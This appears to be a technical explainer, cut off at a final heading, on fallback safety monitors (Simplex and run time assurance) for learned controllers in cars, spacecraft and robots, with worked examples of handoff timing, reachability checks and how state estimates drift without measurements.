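# Handing control from a learned controller to a fallback monitor whose state estimate may be out of date

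## What is a fallback monitor, and what must it know?

A fallback monitor is a safety mechanism that takes control of a machine from its normal controller before harm becomes unavoidable. Engineers use one when the normal controller is too complicated to verify, as a learned controller, a neural network trained from data, usually is. The mechanism consists of a monitor, which continually determines whether the learned controller may keep control, and a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers trust and that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Road vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft have versions of it, and much of the literature calls it run time assurance.

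The monitor's decision depends on the machine's state, which is its position, its speed and whatever else determines how it will move next. A monitor has only a state estimate, a set of values computed from sensor readings, and the estimate gets worse once new readings stop arriving.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which joins the learned controller, the monitor and the backup controller with a switch. Both controllers compute a command on each control cycle. The monitor checks the state and, in many designs, the learned controller's proposed command. The switch then sends one of the two commands to the actuators (the motors, brakes or control surfaces that move the machine).

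Engineers first developed Simplex to safely upgrade control and radar systems while they were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe plants that kept outdated control software because an upgrade might stop production. Using three computers and a majority vote did not solve this, because if engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Simplex lets the new program and the old one give different commands, and it checks the new one against limits on the state of the plant. The researchers demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep upright, and invited audiences to put arbitrary bugs into the software while it ran. They report that control never got worse, but they give no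 measurements.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh, Sha and colleagues, 1998) applied the simplex architecture to a plasma deposition system used in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, describes switching between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used the architecture to defend against cyber-attacks like Stuxnet, and *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended it to some physical failures. Its use with neural networks is more recent. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a pendulum and a small rover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a delivery robot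 that has a controller trained by reinforcement learning and must stay within a metre of its path.

An unverified controller may run under this scheme because safety can be shown by induction, without relying on how that controller works. Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. The monitor passes the learned controller's command only if the machine will still be in such a state afterwards. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and engineers have already shown that it keeps the machine in such states, so the machine never leaves them.

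A fallback monitor is useful because formally verifying all control software is often impractical, as Bak (2009) notes in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. Commercial aviation calls for evidence of safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) stress that a fallback monitor lets engineers retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety proof. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller.

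### The safe set, the recoverable set and the trigger set

A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² has a stopping distance of v²/2a, or 25 metres. It can still stop in time if it is 30 metres from the wall. At 20 metres, it is safe in the narrow sense that it has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the collision. Even with the brakes fully on from that moment, it reaches the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 m/s.

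A monitor that waited for a broken requirement would therefore always act too late. Designers work with three sets of states, one inside the other:

- The **safe set** holds every state that breaks no safety requirement. For the car, that means anywhere in front of the wall at any speed.
- The **recoverable set** lies inside it and holds the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine in the safe set. For the car these are the states with v² ≤ 2ad, where d is the distance to the wall.
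- The **trigger set** lies inside the recoverable set and holds the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. When the machine leaves it, the backup controller takes over.

Names for these two sets vary between papers, and "safe set" can be confusing because Hobbs and colleagues use it for the recoverable set. They call the safe set the "constraint set". Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call the safe set "admissible" and the recoverable set "recoverable".

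The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. If the backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², the same car needs 50 metres to stop, so a state 30 metres from the wall is no longer in the set, even though the brakes could have stopped the car in time. Control theorists use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set that any permitted controller could achieve. In 1995, Sha and colleagues used a cruder measure, the shortest distance between normal operating states and harmful ones, with the edge of a cliff as their example. This measure leaves out momentum, which is what carries the car into the wall from 20 metres away.

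The trigger set has to be smaller than the recoverable set because the machine keeps moving between checks. Mehmood and colleagues shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one control period. Say the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check the car may have covered 2 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. At 20 m/s, then, the trigger set ends 27.8 metres from the wall. (How designers choose this boundary in practice is a question of its own.)

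### Switching and filtering

A Simplex switch replaces the learned controller's command with the backup controller's, whereas a safety filter changes the learned controller's command as little as possible. The common kind of filter solves a small optimisation problem on every cycle to find the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies a safety constraint.

The constraint uses a function h that is zero on the edge of the recoverable set and positive inside it. For the car, h = 2ad − v². The filter lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. The rate of change of h must be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a vehicle with a maximum acceleration of 1. Rescaled to the car, with α(h) equal to h per second, the rule limits acceleration to at most h/(2v) − a.

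Suppose the learned controller commands 3 m/s² of acceleration at 20 m/s. The filter reduces this to 2 m/s² at 50 metres from the wall. It commands braking at 2 m/s² at 40 metres, braking at 6 m/s² at 30 metres, and full braking at 25 metres. The switch allows the full 3 m/s² of acceleration until 27.8 metres from the wall, then brakes at 8 m/s².

The filter is easier on passengers and machinery, and it avoids chatter, the rapid flipping between two controllers that a simple switch can produce near its boundary. But it needs derivatives of the machine's equations and more computing power. It also tends to intervene earlier. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds against the same wall and found the filters slightly more conservative. Neither kind protects against a bad estimate. If the estimated distance is 5 metres too long, the switch acts 5 metres late and the filter, at 20 m/s, permits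 2 m/s² too much acceleration.

### What a state estimate is

An estimator produces the state estimate by repeating two steps. It first predicts the current state from the previous estimate and the last command, using a model of how the machine moves, and increases the uncertainty because the model is imperfect. When a measurement arrives, the estimator corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards the measurement. The Kalman filter, the standard method, sets the size of that move by comparing the prediction's uncertainty with the measurement's.

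Suppose the prediction puts the wall 28 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres measures 29 metres. The correction moves the estimate a fraction 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.8 of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The new estimate is 28.8 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres, slightly lower than the sensor's.

When measurements stop, the estimator can keep predicting the state, which is called dead reckoning. The estimate still changes every cycle and carries a current timestamp, so it looks fresh even though it contains no new measurements. The age of an estimate therefore counts from when the sensor took the newest measurement in it, not from when that measurement arrived or when the estimate was last computed. If different sensors supply different quantities, each quantity has its own age. For example,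 a car's speed estimate may be based on a wheel sensor reading that is 10 milliseconds old, while its estimated distance to the wall is based on a radar reading that is 300 milliseconds old.

Most safety proofs leave this out. The algorithms of Hobbs and colleagues take the current state as an input. Mehmood and colleagues explicitly assume that each robot in their flocking example can accurately sense its neighbours' positions and velocities. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's states are observable, which in control theory means that one can reconstruct them from the outputs. The monitor may still not have them at the moment of decision.

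Assuming a known state is a reasonable division of labour, since proving that the machine stays inside a set is hard enough even then. But the proof applies to the true state, which may be outside the trigger set when the estimate is inside it. To apply the proof to an estimate, the monitor needs an error bound, which limits how far the true state can be from the estimate, and must check that every state within that bound is in the trigger set. If the car's distance estimate may be off by 2 metres, the boundary moves from 27.8 to 29.8 metres. The Kalman filter's standard deviation supports only a probabilistic bound, and only while the filter's model holds; a guarantee needs hard limits on sensor error and disturbances. How fast the bound grows without measurements depends on the machine and its sensors.

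### Old, noisy and false estimates

Engineers tend to say "bad data" for three different faults, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

An **old** estimate was right when the sensor took the measurement but has not been updated since. Suppose the radar measured 30 metres to the wall 0.3 seconds ago. At 20 m/s, the car is now 24 metres away. The monitor still places the car in the trigger set, but the car has already left the recoverable set, and full braking would end in an impact at 4 m/s. Predicting the current distance corrects most of this error if the estimator has the age of the reading and the speed of the car.

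**Noisy** estimates scatter around the true value. If the reading is 30 metres, the wall may be at 29 or 31. Averaging more measurements reduces the scatter, and a fixed margin can cover the rest.

A **false** estimate can be recent and steady. Suppose the radar has locked onto something behind the wall and repeatedly returns 60 metres. The time stamp won't show the error, and averaging the readings reduces noise without correcting it. A second source of information helps if it does not share the fault.

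The faults also combine, as when a frozen sensor repeats its last reading with a new time stamp, which makes old data look current. Hobbs and colleagues list two software checks that designers use, one for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and one for values outside a reasonable range. A frozen radar that keeps transmitting a reading of 30 metres passes both checks.

In the designs that Hobbs and colleagues survey, a separate failure monitor looks for failed or stale sensor signals and stops the safety system from acting on them. For example, Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, must not start a recovery while one of its supporting subsystems has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit the aircraft might roll inverted and pull down into the terrain. This rule makes sense for an F-16 because a pilot is flying it, but if the normal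 controller is an unverified neural network, the same rule leaves that network in control and unmonitored.

### From sensor to actuator

The estimate is somewhat out of date even when nothing has failed. Handoff latency is the time between when a handoff is needed and when the backup controller's command takes physical effect. It includes the same delays that age the estimate, plus later ones. The figures below are invented and describe a car whose distance sensor takes a reading every 50 milliseconds.

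| Stage | Longest delay | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the sensor's next reading | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Processing inside the sensor | 20 ms | 70 ms |
| Transmission to the computer | 10 ms | 80 ms |
| Estimator: waiting and computing | 10 ms | 90 ms |
| Monitor: waiting and computing | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| Switching and sending the command | 20 ms | 120 ms |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 180 ms | 300 ms |

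The first five rows give the estimate's greatest age in normal running, because each reading remains the newest until the next one comes through. All seven rows give the handoff latency. The two overlap, so a designer who adds them counts 100 milliseconds twice. Replacing the 0.1 seconds assumed earlier with 300 milliseconds moves the edge of the trigger set at 20 m/s from 27.8 to 33.4 metres from the wall.

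Published guarantees often cover only part of the delay between a violation and the actuators' response. For the three-computer version of Simplex, Sha and colleagues proved that the group replaces a faulty leading computer within two of the group's longest sampling periods after a violation becomes detectable. This bound excludes the time before the violation becomes detectable and the time the actuators need after the replacement.

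The entries are also less stable than they look in a table. Nesti and colleagues point out that the software and hardware for running neural networks are designed for good average speed, so the outputs arrive with highly variable delays. Their design keeps sensing, monitoring and the backup controller in a separate protected part of the computer, so a slow network delays only its own commands. The protection is weaker if a neural network also computes the car's position from camera images, because its delays then add to the age of the estimate.

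## When should the monitor take over if its information is current?

If its state estimate is current and accurate, the monitor should take over at the last moment when the backup controller is still certain to succeed. Taking over later risks an accident, and taking over earlier loses some of the learned controller's performance without making the machine safer. The right moment is hard to find because the machine keeps moving during the handoff, and the monitor may not know what the learned controller will command in the meantime.

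### The last safe moment for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The road is wetter than before, so the backup controller can brake at only 6 m/s². The handoff latency is 0.3 seconds. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. If the car held its speed during the latency, it would cover another 6 metres, so the handoff would have to start at least 39.3 metres from the obstacle.

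But the learned controller is still driving for those 0.3 seconds, and it may be speeding up. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², the calculation becomes:

- Distance covered during the latency: 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 metres.
- Speed when the brakes take effect: 20 + 2 × 0.3 = 20.6 m/s.
- Stopping distance from that speed: 20.6²/(2 × 6) = 35.36 metres.

The total is 41.45 metres, so the monitor must take over at about 41.5 metres. Nearly all of the extra 2.1 metres comes from the longer stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

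A monitor can also track this as time. At 50 metres, the accelerating car has 0.61 seconds before it leaves the recoverable set. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) has the backup controller take over once the certified time left is one sampling period or less, but its safety proof assumes that the switch is instantaneous. On a real car, the monitor has to compare the time left with the whole handoff latency, which again means taking over at 41.5 metres.

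### Shrinking the recoverable set by a margin

The simplest switching rule assumes the worst possible command, whatever the learned controller's current command is. To set the margin, Mehmood and colleagues take the function h that safety filters also use, find the fastest rate at which it could fall from the current state, and multiply that rate by the length of one control period. The backup controller takes over if h is smaller than this margin.

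For this car h = 12d − v², where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 20 m/s, with the learned controller accelerating at 2 m/s², h falls by 320 per second. At that rate it would fall by 96 in 0.3 seconds, so the monitor would switch when h drops below 96, at 41.3 metres. That is 12 centimetres too close to the obstacle, because the car gains speed during the 0.3 seconds and h falls faster. A designer who wants a guarantee has to use the fastest rate during the interval, which gives a slightly cautious 41.6 metres.

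This margin rule needs only one comparison per cycle, but it depends on 2 m/s² being a true limit. The motor or a separate limiter has to enforce that limit because nobody has verified the learned controller. The backup controller must also be strong enough to reverse whatever the learned controller has done. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which applies these sets to mobile phone networks, formally requires the backup controller's commands to have a higher limit than the learned controller's.

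The drawback is that the margin is the same whatever the learned controller is doing. The monitor takes over the car at the same distance whether the learned controller has already begun to brake or is speeding up.

### Computing where the next command leads

If the monitor sees the learned controller's command before it reaches the actuators, it can work out the effect of that particular command. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, set out the procedure:

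1. Read the current state and the learned controller's command.
2. Compute the reachable set under that command, both for every moment of the next decision period and for its end.
3. Check that no state along the way is unsafe.
4. Check that every state at the end is recoverable.

If either check fails, the backup controller takes over. The computation produces a set of possible states because a gust of wind or an error in the model could mean the machine ends up somewhere slightly different. A single unrecoverable state in the set triggers the handoff, even if the machine would probably have ended up in another state.

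The proof uses the same induction as other Simplex designs. It assumes that the hardware works and that the command stays the same for the whole period.

For the car, this reachability rule lets the monitor take over later when the learned controller is careful. The handoff can wait until 39.3 metres if the command is to hold the speed, and until 37.3 metres if it is to brake gently at 2 m/s². But the command that the monitor checked has to govern the car for the full 0.3 seconds. If the learned controller can send a new command in that time, the monitor must allow for the worst one it could send, which removes much of the advantage.

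Recoverability is the harder check, because from a recoverable state the machine must stay safe under the backup controller forever. Reachability calculations overestimate the set of reachable states a little at each step, and over a long horizon the estimate can become too large to be useful. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a barrier certificate, a function B that is positive in every unsafe state and never increases while the backup controller is driving. A machine that starts with B at or below zero therefore can't reach an unsafe state. For the car, B = v² − 12d works. Under full braking, v² and 12d both fall at a rate of 12v, so B stays constant, and beyond the obstacle, where d is negative, B is positive. The monitor then needs reachability calculations only for the next decision period, when the overestimate is still small.

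*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) likewise leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged as long as a certified switch is still possible. Its method needs an accurate model only of how the machine behaves under the backup controller.

### Real-time reachability

The monitor has to finish these calculations before the next decision is due. Doing them all in advance is rarely possible. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2014), Bak, Johnson and colleagues consider a machine with 11 state variables. Dividing the range of each into 100 steps gives 10²² starting points. Simulating them all, at one microsecond each, would take 317 million years.

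A quicker method finds the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that fits inside the recoverable set and that the backup controller provably keeps the machine inside. But many recoverable states lie outside this ellipsoid, and the margin for the worst command excludes still more.

Bak and colleagues let the machine leave the ellipsoid if it can certainly get back. On each cycle, the monitor computes what happens if the learned controller's command takes effect for one more cycle and the backup controller then takes over. If the whole reachable set returns to the ellipsoid without breaking a safety requirement on the way, the learned controller keeps control. The calculation can stop once the set is inside the ellipsoid, since engineers have already proved what happens there. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a similar test, and *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal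 Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a monitor that also stores the recovery commands the test finds as a backup plan.

The program represents the reachable set as a box. It calculates the fastest that the state could move out through each face, moves each face outward at that speed for one time step, and repeats this until it has covered the required time. The first pass uses long time steps, so it finishes quickly but makes the box too large. The program then halves the step and starts again, repeating this until its time runs out. A box that is too large may cause an unnecessary handoff, but it still includes any dangerous state that the system could reach, so the monitor can use the result as soon as the first pass is complete.

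Bak and colleagues tested this on a model of an inverted pendulum with four state variables. They report that the region open to the learned controller expanded by 227% compared with the ellipsoid method, and that the largest possible expansion, estimated from simulations, was 247%. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the verified region as "over twice as large" and reports that the program also ran on small embedded processors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applied the method to autonomous vehicles, where the safety controller takes over if the reachable set touches an obstacle.

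Later designs move more of the work back to the design stage. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports an average of 0.0281 milliseconds per check in a control period of 50 milliseconds. The slowest check took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average. A safety argument has to use the longest time a check could take, which may be longer than the slowest one observed.

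### Too late and too early

If the handoff comes one metre too late at 20 m/s, a delay of 0.05 seconds, the car is one metre short of the distance it needs to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 1) = 3.5 m/s, or about 12 km/h. Impact speed grows with the square root of the missing distance, so the first metre adds the most, and a handoff four metres late is only twice as fast at impact as one that is one metre late.

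An early handoff does less harm each time than a late one, but it can happen far more often. A monitor that switched at 60 metres would stop the car 18.5 metres short of the obstacle, even when the learned controller was about to brake or steer round it. Passengers would then get an unnecessary hard stop, and a car behind might run into them. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and task success alongside latency and recovery success, because a monitor that constantly stops the machine can look safe.

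### Giving the controller time to recover

A controller that is adapting to a fault may look dangerous for a while and then recover by itself. A monitor that intervenes at the first sign of trouble prevents that recovery. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found this problem in a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers which actuators have failed and adjusts to them. For faults within its training range, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none. But the monitor put the spacecraft into a safe hold and kept it there, which could keep even a capable controller from acting.

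Shojaei's remedy is to let the controller continue while it adapts, but have the monitor take over if recovery exceeds a deadline. The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, which turns past observations into a limit with a known error rate. In the method's basic form, engineers time a set of recoveries that they did not use to train the controller. If they have 99 recovery times, they can use the 95th shortest as the deadline. A new recovery drawn from the same conditions then has at least a 95% chance of meeting the deadline, whatever the distribution of recovery times.

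With this deadline, the controller remained "94.5% autonomous" while the monitor still caught failures to recover. But the guarantee depends on new faults resembling the old ones. For faults beyond the original training range, a retrained controller recovered only 57–67% of the time.

The deadline also measures how long a recovery normally takes, which may be longer than the machine can safely wait. A spacecraft turning slowly in empty space may be able to wait for minutes, but the car at 41.5 metres cannot wait at all. The monitor should therefore take over at the conformal deadline or at the last moment when the backup controller can still succeed, whichever comes first.

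The backup controller's recovery can also need a deadline. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates separate proofs that the monitor checks often enough and that recovery finishes within a set time. Many older designs guarantee only that the machine recovers eventually, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), which proposes a backup controller with a guaranteed recovery time.

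### Are alarms early enough to help?

Many robot monitors can't calculate a recoverable set, because nobody has an exact model of, for example, a hand grasping a block. They check for warning signs instead, such as jerky movements or a lack of progress. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the alarms from such monitors come early enough to be useful.

The researchers used simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They ran 1,562 attempts at various tasks, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted the simulation from the saved states 128,340 times, with small random disturbances. In some restarts the model carried on. In others the arm first followed a fixed recovery routine in which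 it froze, sometimes released the object, and drew back. A state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%, which is far weaker than the guarantee a Simplex design needs.

The model OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the main set of tasks. Only 14 of those failures included a state from which the model could have recovered by carrying on, and the last such state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Where the robot later dropped an object, the drop came a median of 34 steps after that point, so the attempt was probably lost well before anything looked wrong. Allowing the recovery routine as well raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 34, but in a test with noisier movements, the routine reduced recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41.

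When the model kept control, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare the two. Alarms at random times were also late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. The window for a useful alarm was often so short that almost any monitor would have missed it, which weakens the evidence against these monitors.

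False alarms were the larger problem when an alarm made the robot stop and start again. The researchers weighted a restart at 1 and a typical successful attempt at 0.1. One monitor, which looked for a lack of progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133. Stopping there saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 restarts. A false alarm lost the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts, because the robot had to begin again on a task it would have completed. Since only about 14% of attempts failed, the monitor could interrupt at most 1.01% of the attempts that would have succeeded and still break even, but it interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only at a false-alarm rate of 2.0–3.3%.

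These figures don't carry over directly to a car or an aircraft. Every failure in the study was a timeout, which wasted time but caused no damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one restart, and a correct alarm prevented that damage, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11% by the same calculation, and the monitor would be worth having. Engineers would accept many more false alarms to prevent a collision that could kill someone.

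The response to the alarm also matters. When the same alarms triggered the recovery routine instead of a restart, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But on the main tasks, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

### When the learned controller can try again

Some learned controllers propose several commands and use the first one that the monitor accepts. If the monitor tests each command separately and sometimes errs, this can let a bad command through. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give an example in which every proposed command is bad and the monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it rejects ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance that it accepts a bad command is about 0.40. With fifty proposals, that chance is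 about 0.92.

This can happen if the learned controller keeps proposing different commands until one passes, even if it isn't trying to deceive the monitor. The risk depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If they all have the same cause, such as one wrong sensor reading, all ten commands pass or fail together and the risk stays at 5%. If no two errors ever occur together, the risk after ten tries is 50%.

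Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor approve a whole set of commands at once, with a limit on the probability that the set contains any bad command. The learned controller can then choose any command in the set, and further attempts don't increase the risk. For the car at 40 metres, the monitor would allow braking, holding speed, or accelerating at up to about 0.6 m/s². If the learned controller outputs any other command, the backup controller takes over.

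Small risks can add up over many decisions. If a monitor makes 20 decisions per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of approving a set that contains a bad command, the chance of approving at least one such set in an hour could be up to 7%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, as in the reachability rule, so that the only statistical risk left in the monitor's decision is an error in the state estimate.

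## How fast does a state estimate lose accuracy without new measurements?

How fast a state estimate loses accuracy depends mainly on whether the machine's own motion shrinks or amplifies small errors. In a stable machine they die away, so the estimate gets only slightly worse during a gap in the measurements, but in an unstable one, such as a pendulum balanced upright, they grow exponentially. The answer also depends on whether engineers need a typical error or a guaranteed limit, and on which motion sensors still work during the gap.

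### A Kalman filter that only predicts

If a measurement does not arrive, a Kalman filter skips the correction and keeps its prediction as the new estimate. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives this rule by treating a missing measurement as one with infinite variance, which contains no information.

Suppose the state is a single number that changes by a factor a in each time step, plus a random disturbance with variance Q. Each step also multiplies any error in the estimate by a, and so multiplies the error variance P by a². The disturbance then adds Q:

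P_(k+1) = a²·P_k + Q

After k missed measurements, the disturbances have contributed Q·(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2k−2)). This is a geometric series, so the total is:

P_k = a^(2k)·P_0 + Q·(a^(2k) − 1)/(a² − 1)

If a = 1.2 and P_0 = Q = 0.01, the standard deviation starts at 0.10. After five missed measurements, the original error contributes 0.062 to the variance and the disturbances contribute 0.118, so the standard deviation is √0.180, or about 0.42. A perfect measurement at the start would have reduced it only to 0.34, because most of the variance comes from disturbances during the gap.

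If a = 1, each term of the series is 1 and the formula becomes P_k = P_0 + kQ. The standard deviations for three values of a are:

| Missed measurements | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.11 |

When a = 0.8, the standard deviation never goes above 0.17, however long the gap lasts, but when a = 1.2, it eventually grows by 20% with every missed measurement.

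Even if the model is exactly right and the disturbances are Gaussian, the true error is more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time.

### A guaranteed bound

To guarantee a limit, engineers assume the worst disturbance at every moment. Suppose the true state changes at a rate f(x) plus a disturbance of at most w, and the estimator predicts using f alone. The calculation also needs the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that f can change per unit of change in the state. If the estimate is wrong by e, the model's rate of change is wrong by at most Le, and the disturbance can add w. In the worst case:

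de/dt = Le + w

The quantity e + w/L then grows at L times its own size, which is exponential growth. If the error starts at e_0, the bound after time t is:

e(t) = (e_0 + w/L)·exp(Lt) − w/L

With L = 1 per second and e_0 = w = 0.1, the bound is 0.44 after one second, 1.4 after two seconds and 30 after five.

This bound is often much larger than the real error because the Lipschitz constant L measures how strongly the dynamics respond to a change in the state, but not whether the response makes the error larger or smaller. Even if a machine's dynamics steadily shrink the error, L is positive, so the bound grows exponentially.

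The exponential also multiplies e_0, so a gap in measurements adds more error if the last measurement was noisy. *Beyond Freshness and Semantics* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on control when a learned controller used old observations to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Without measurement noise, the controller kept the pole up in every run with observations up to five steps old. With noise, it succeeded in 85% of runs with observations one step old and 22% with observations three steps old.

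### Separate bounds for position and velocity

Most vehicles have a structure that allows a tighter guarantee. A disturbance changes a vehicle's velocity first, and its position changes only as a result. Breeden, Zaccarian and Panagou (2024), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Sporadic Measurements and Dwell Time Constraints*, therefore give position and velocity separate error bounds, ρ_r and ρ_v:

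dρ_r/dt = ρ_v

dρ_v/dt = ℓ_r·ρ_r + ℓ_v·ρ_v + w

The constants ℓ_r and ℓ_v limit how strongly the vehicle's acceleration depends on its position and velocity. In a simple car model, acceleration depends only on the command, so both constants are zero. The position bound is then ρ_r + ρ_v·t + ½wt², with ρ_r and ρ_v taken at the last measurement.

Suppose a car's position is known to within 0.5 metres and its speed to within 0.1 m/s, and unknown forces can accelerate it by up to 0.5 m/s². The separate bounds give a position error of at most 0.85 metres after one second without measurements and 7.25 metres after five. The formula with a single constant has L = 1 per second here, because an error of 1 m/s in speed changes the position error by a metre every second. This formula gives a bound of 2.2 metres after one second and 149 metres after five.

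Breeden and colleagues developed the method for satellites, which usually cannot measure their own position and depend on scheduled measurements from ground stations. A new measurement resets both bounds, and each thruster firing adds a known maximum error to the velocity bound. If a command takes effect after a delay, the controller can run the prediction and both bounds forward through that delay.

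In one of the two simulations used to test the method, a satellite in a low elliptical orbit approached another while avoiding seven forbidden zones. Its thrusters could be wrong by 5% of each firing, up to 5 m/s. The safety condition held for gaps of up to 390 seconds between measurements, and the longest gap in the simulations shown was 360 seconds.

The other satellite had to stay within 10 kilometres of a point in geosynchronous orbit, using weak continuous thrust. Ground stations measured its position to within 5 metres and its velocity to within 5 millimetres per second. The safety condition held for gaps of up to 8.18 hours, 75 times as long. Over that time, the acceleration from sunlight, which Breeden and colleagues put at 4.56 millionths of a metre per second squared, adds about 2 kilometres to the position bound, before counting gravity or thruster errors.

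The second simulation also succeeded with gaps of 11.4 hours. Breeden and colleagues attribute this to their cautious assumption about thruster error. The guarantee still ends at 8.18 hours, because one successful run does not rule out failure in the worst case.

### Drift in inertial navigation

During a gap in external measurements, a machine can still track its motion with inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure its acceleration, and gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning. A computer adds up these readings to update its estimates of velocity, position and orientation, so the sensors' errors add up too.

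The simplest error is a bias, a constant offset in the reading. After time t, an accelerometer bias b produces a velocity error of bt and a position error of ½bt². *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy ECE course page, includes an exercise with a bias of 0.02 m/s², which produces a position error of 36 metres after 60 seconds.

After 30 seconds without a position fix, the position estimate is wrong by 9 metres and the velocity estimate by 0.6 m/s. If a fix then corrects only the position, the position error grows by 27 metres over the next 30 seconds, compared with 9 metres if the estimator also uses the fix to correct the velocity.

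Gyroscope bias usually causes larger errors. After time t, a bias of ω makes the orientation estimate wrong by an angle ωt. The computer uses this estimate to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, so an error in the vertical direction leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about gωt. Integrating this once gives a velocity error of ½gωt², and integrating again gives a position error of gωt³/6.

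Very small angles matter because gravity is much stronger than most accelerations of a vehicle. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, gives the example of a constant tilt of 0.05 degrees, which leaves a false acceleration of 0.0086 m/s². This produces a position error of 3.9 metres in 30 seconds. (Woodman gives 7.7 metres, which leaves out the factor of one half.)

How fast the estimate loses accuracy depends heavily on sensor quality. Woodman compares how much the bias wanders in two Honeywell gyroscopes. The figure is 0.0035 degrees per hour for a laser gyroscope and up to 70 degrees per hour for a small, cheap one on a silicon chip. If these were constant biases, the t³ formula would give position errors after one minute of 6 millimetres for the laser gyroscope and up to 120 metres for the chip. Noise, temperature changes and calibration errors add to both.

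Woodman also measured the drift of another chip-based unit, an Xsens Mtx. In 500 one-minute recordings of the unit lying still, the calculated position moved by an average of 152.67 metres. Only 1.76 metres of this was vertical, as expected if a small tilt caused the drift. Removing the accelerometer noise from the recordings made almost no difference, and the gyroscopes became the main source of drift after 0.3 seconds. Adding magnetometers, which sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, cut the average error after a minute to around 5 metres.

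The t² and t³ formulas apply to gaps of seconds or a few minutes. Over longer gaps, horizontal errors oscillate with a period of 84.4 minutes because of how the computer keeps track of the vertical on a round Earth. USAFA ECE recommends drift tests of at least 85 minutes, since a shorter test measures only part of the cycle and can give a misleading drift rate.

### Random losses

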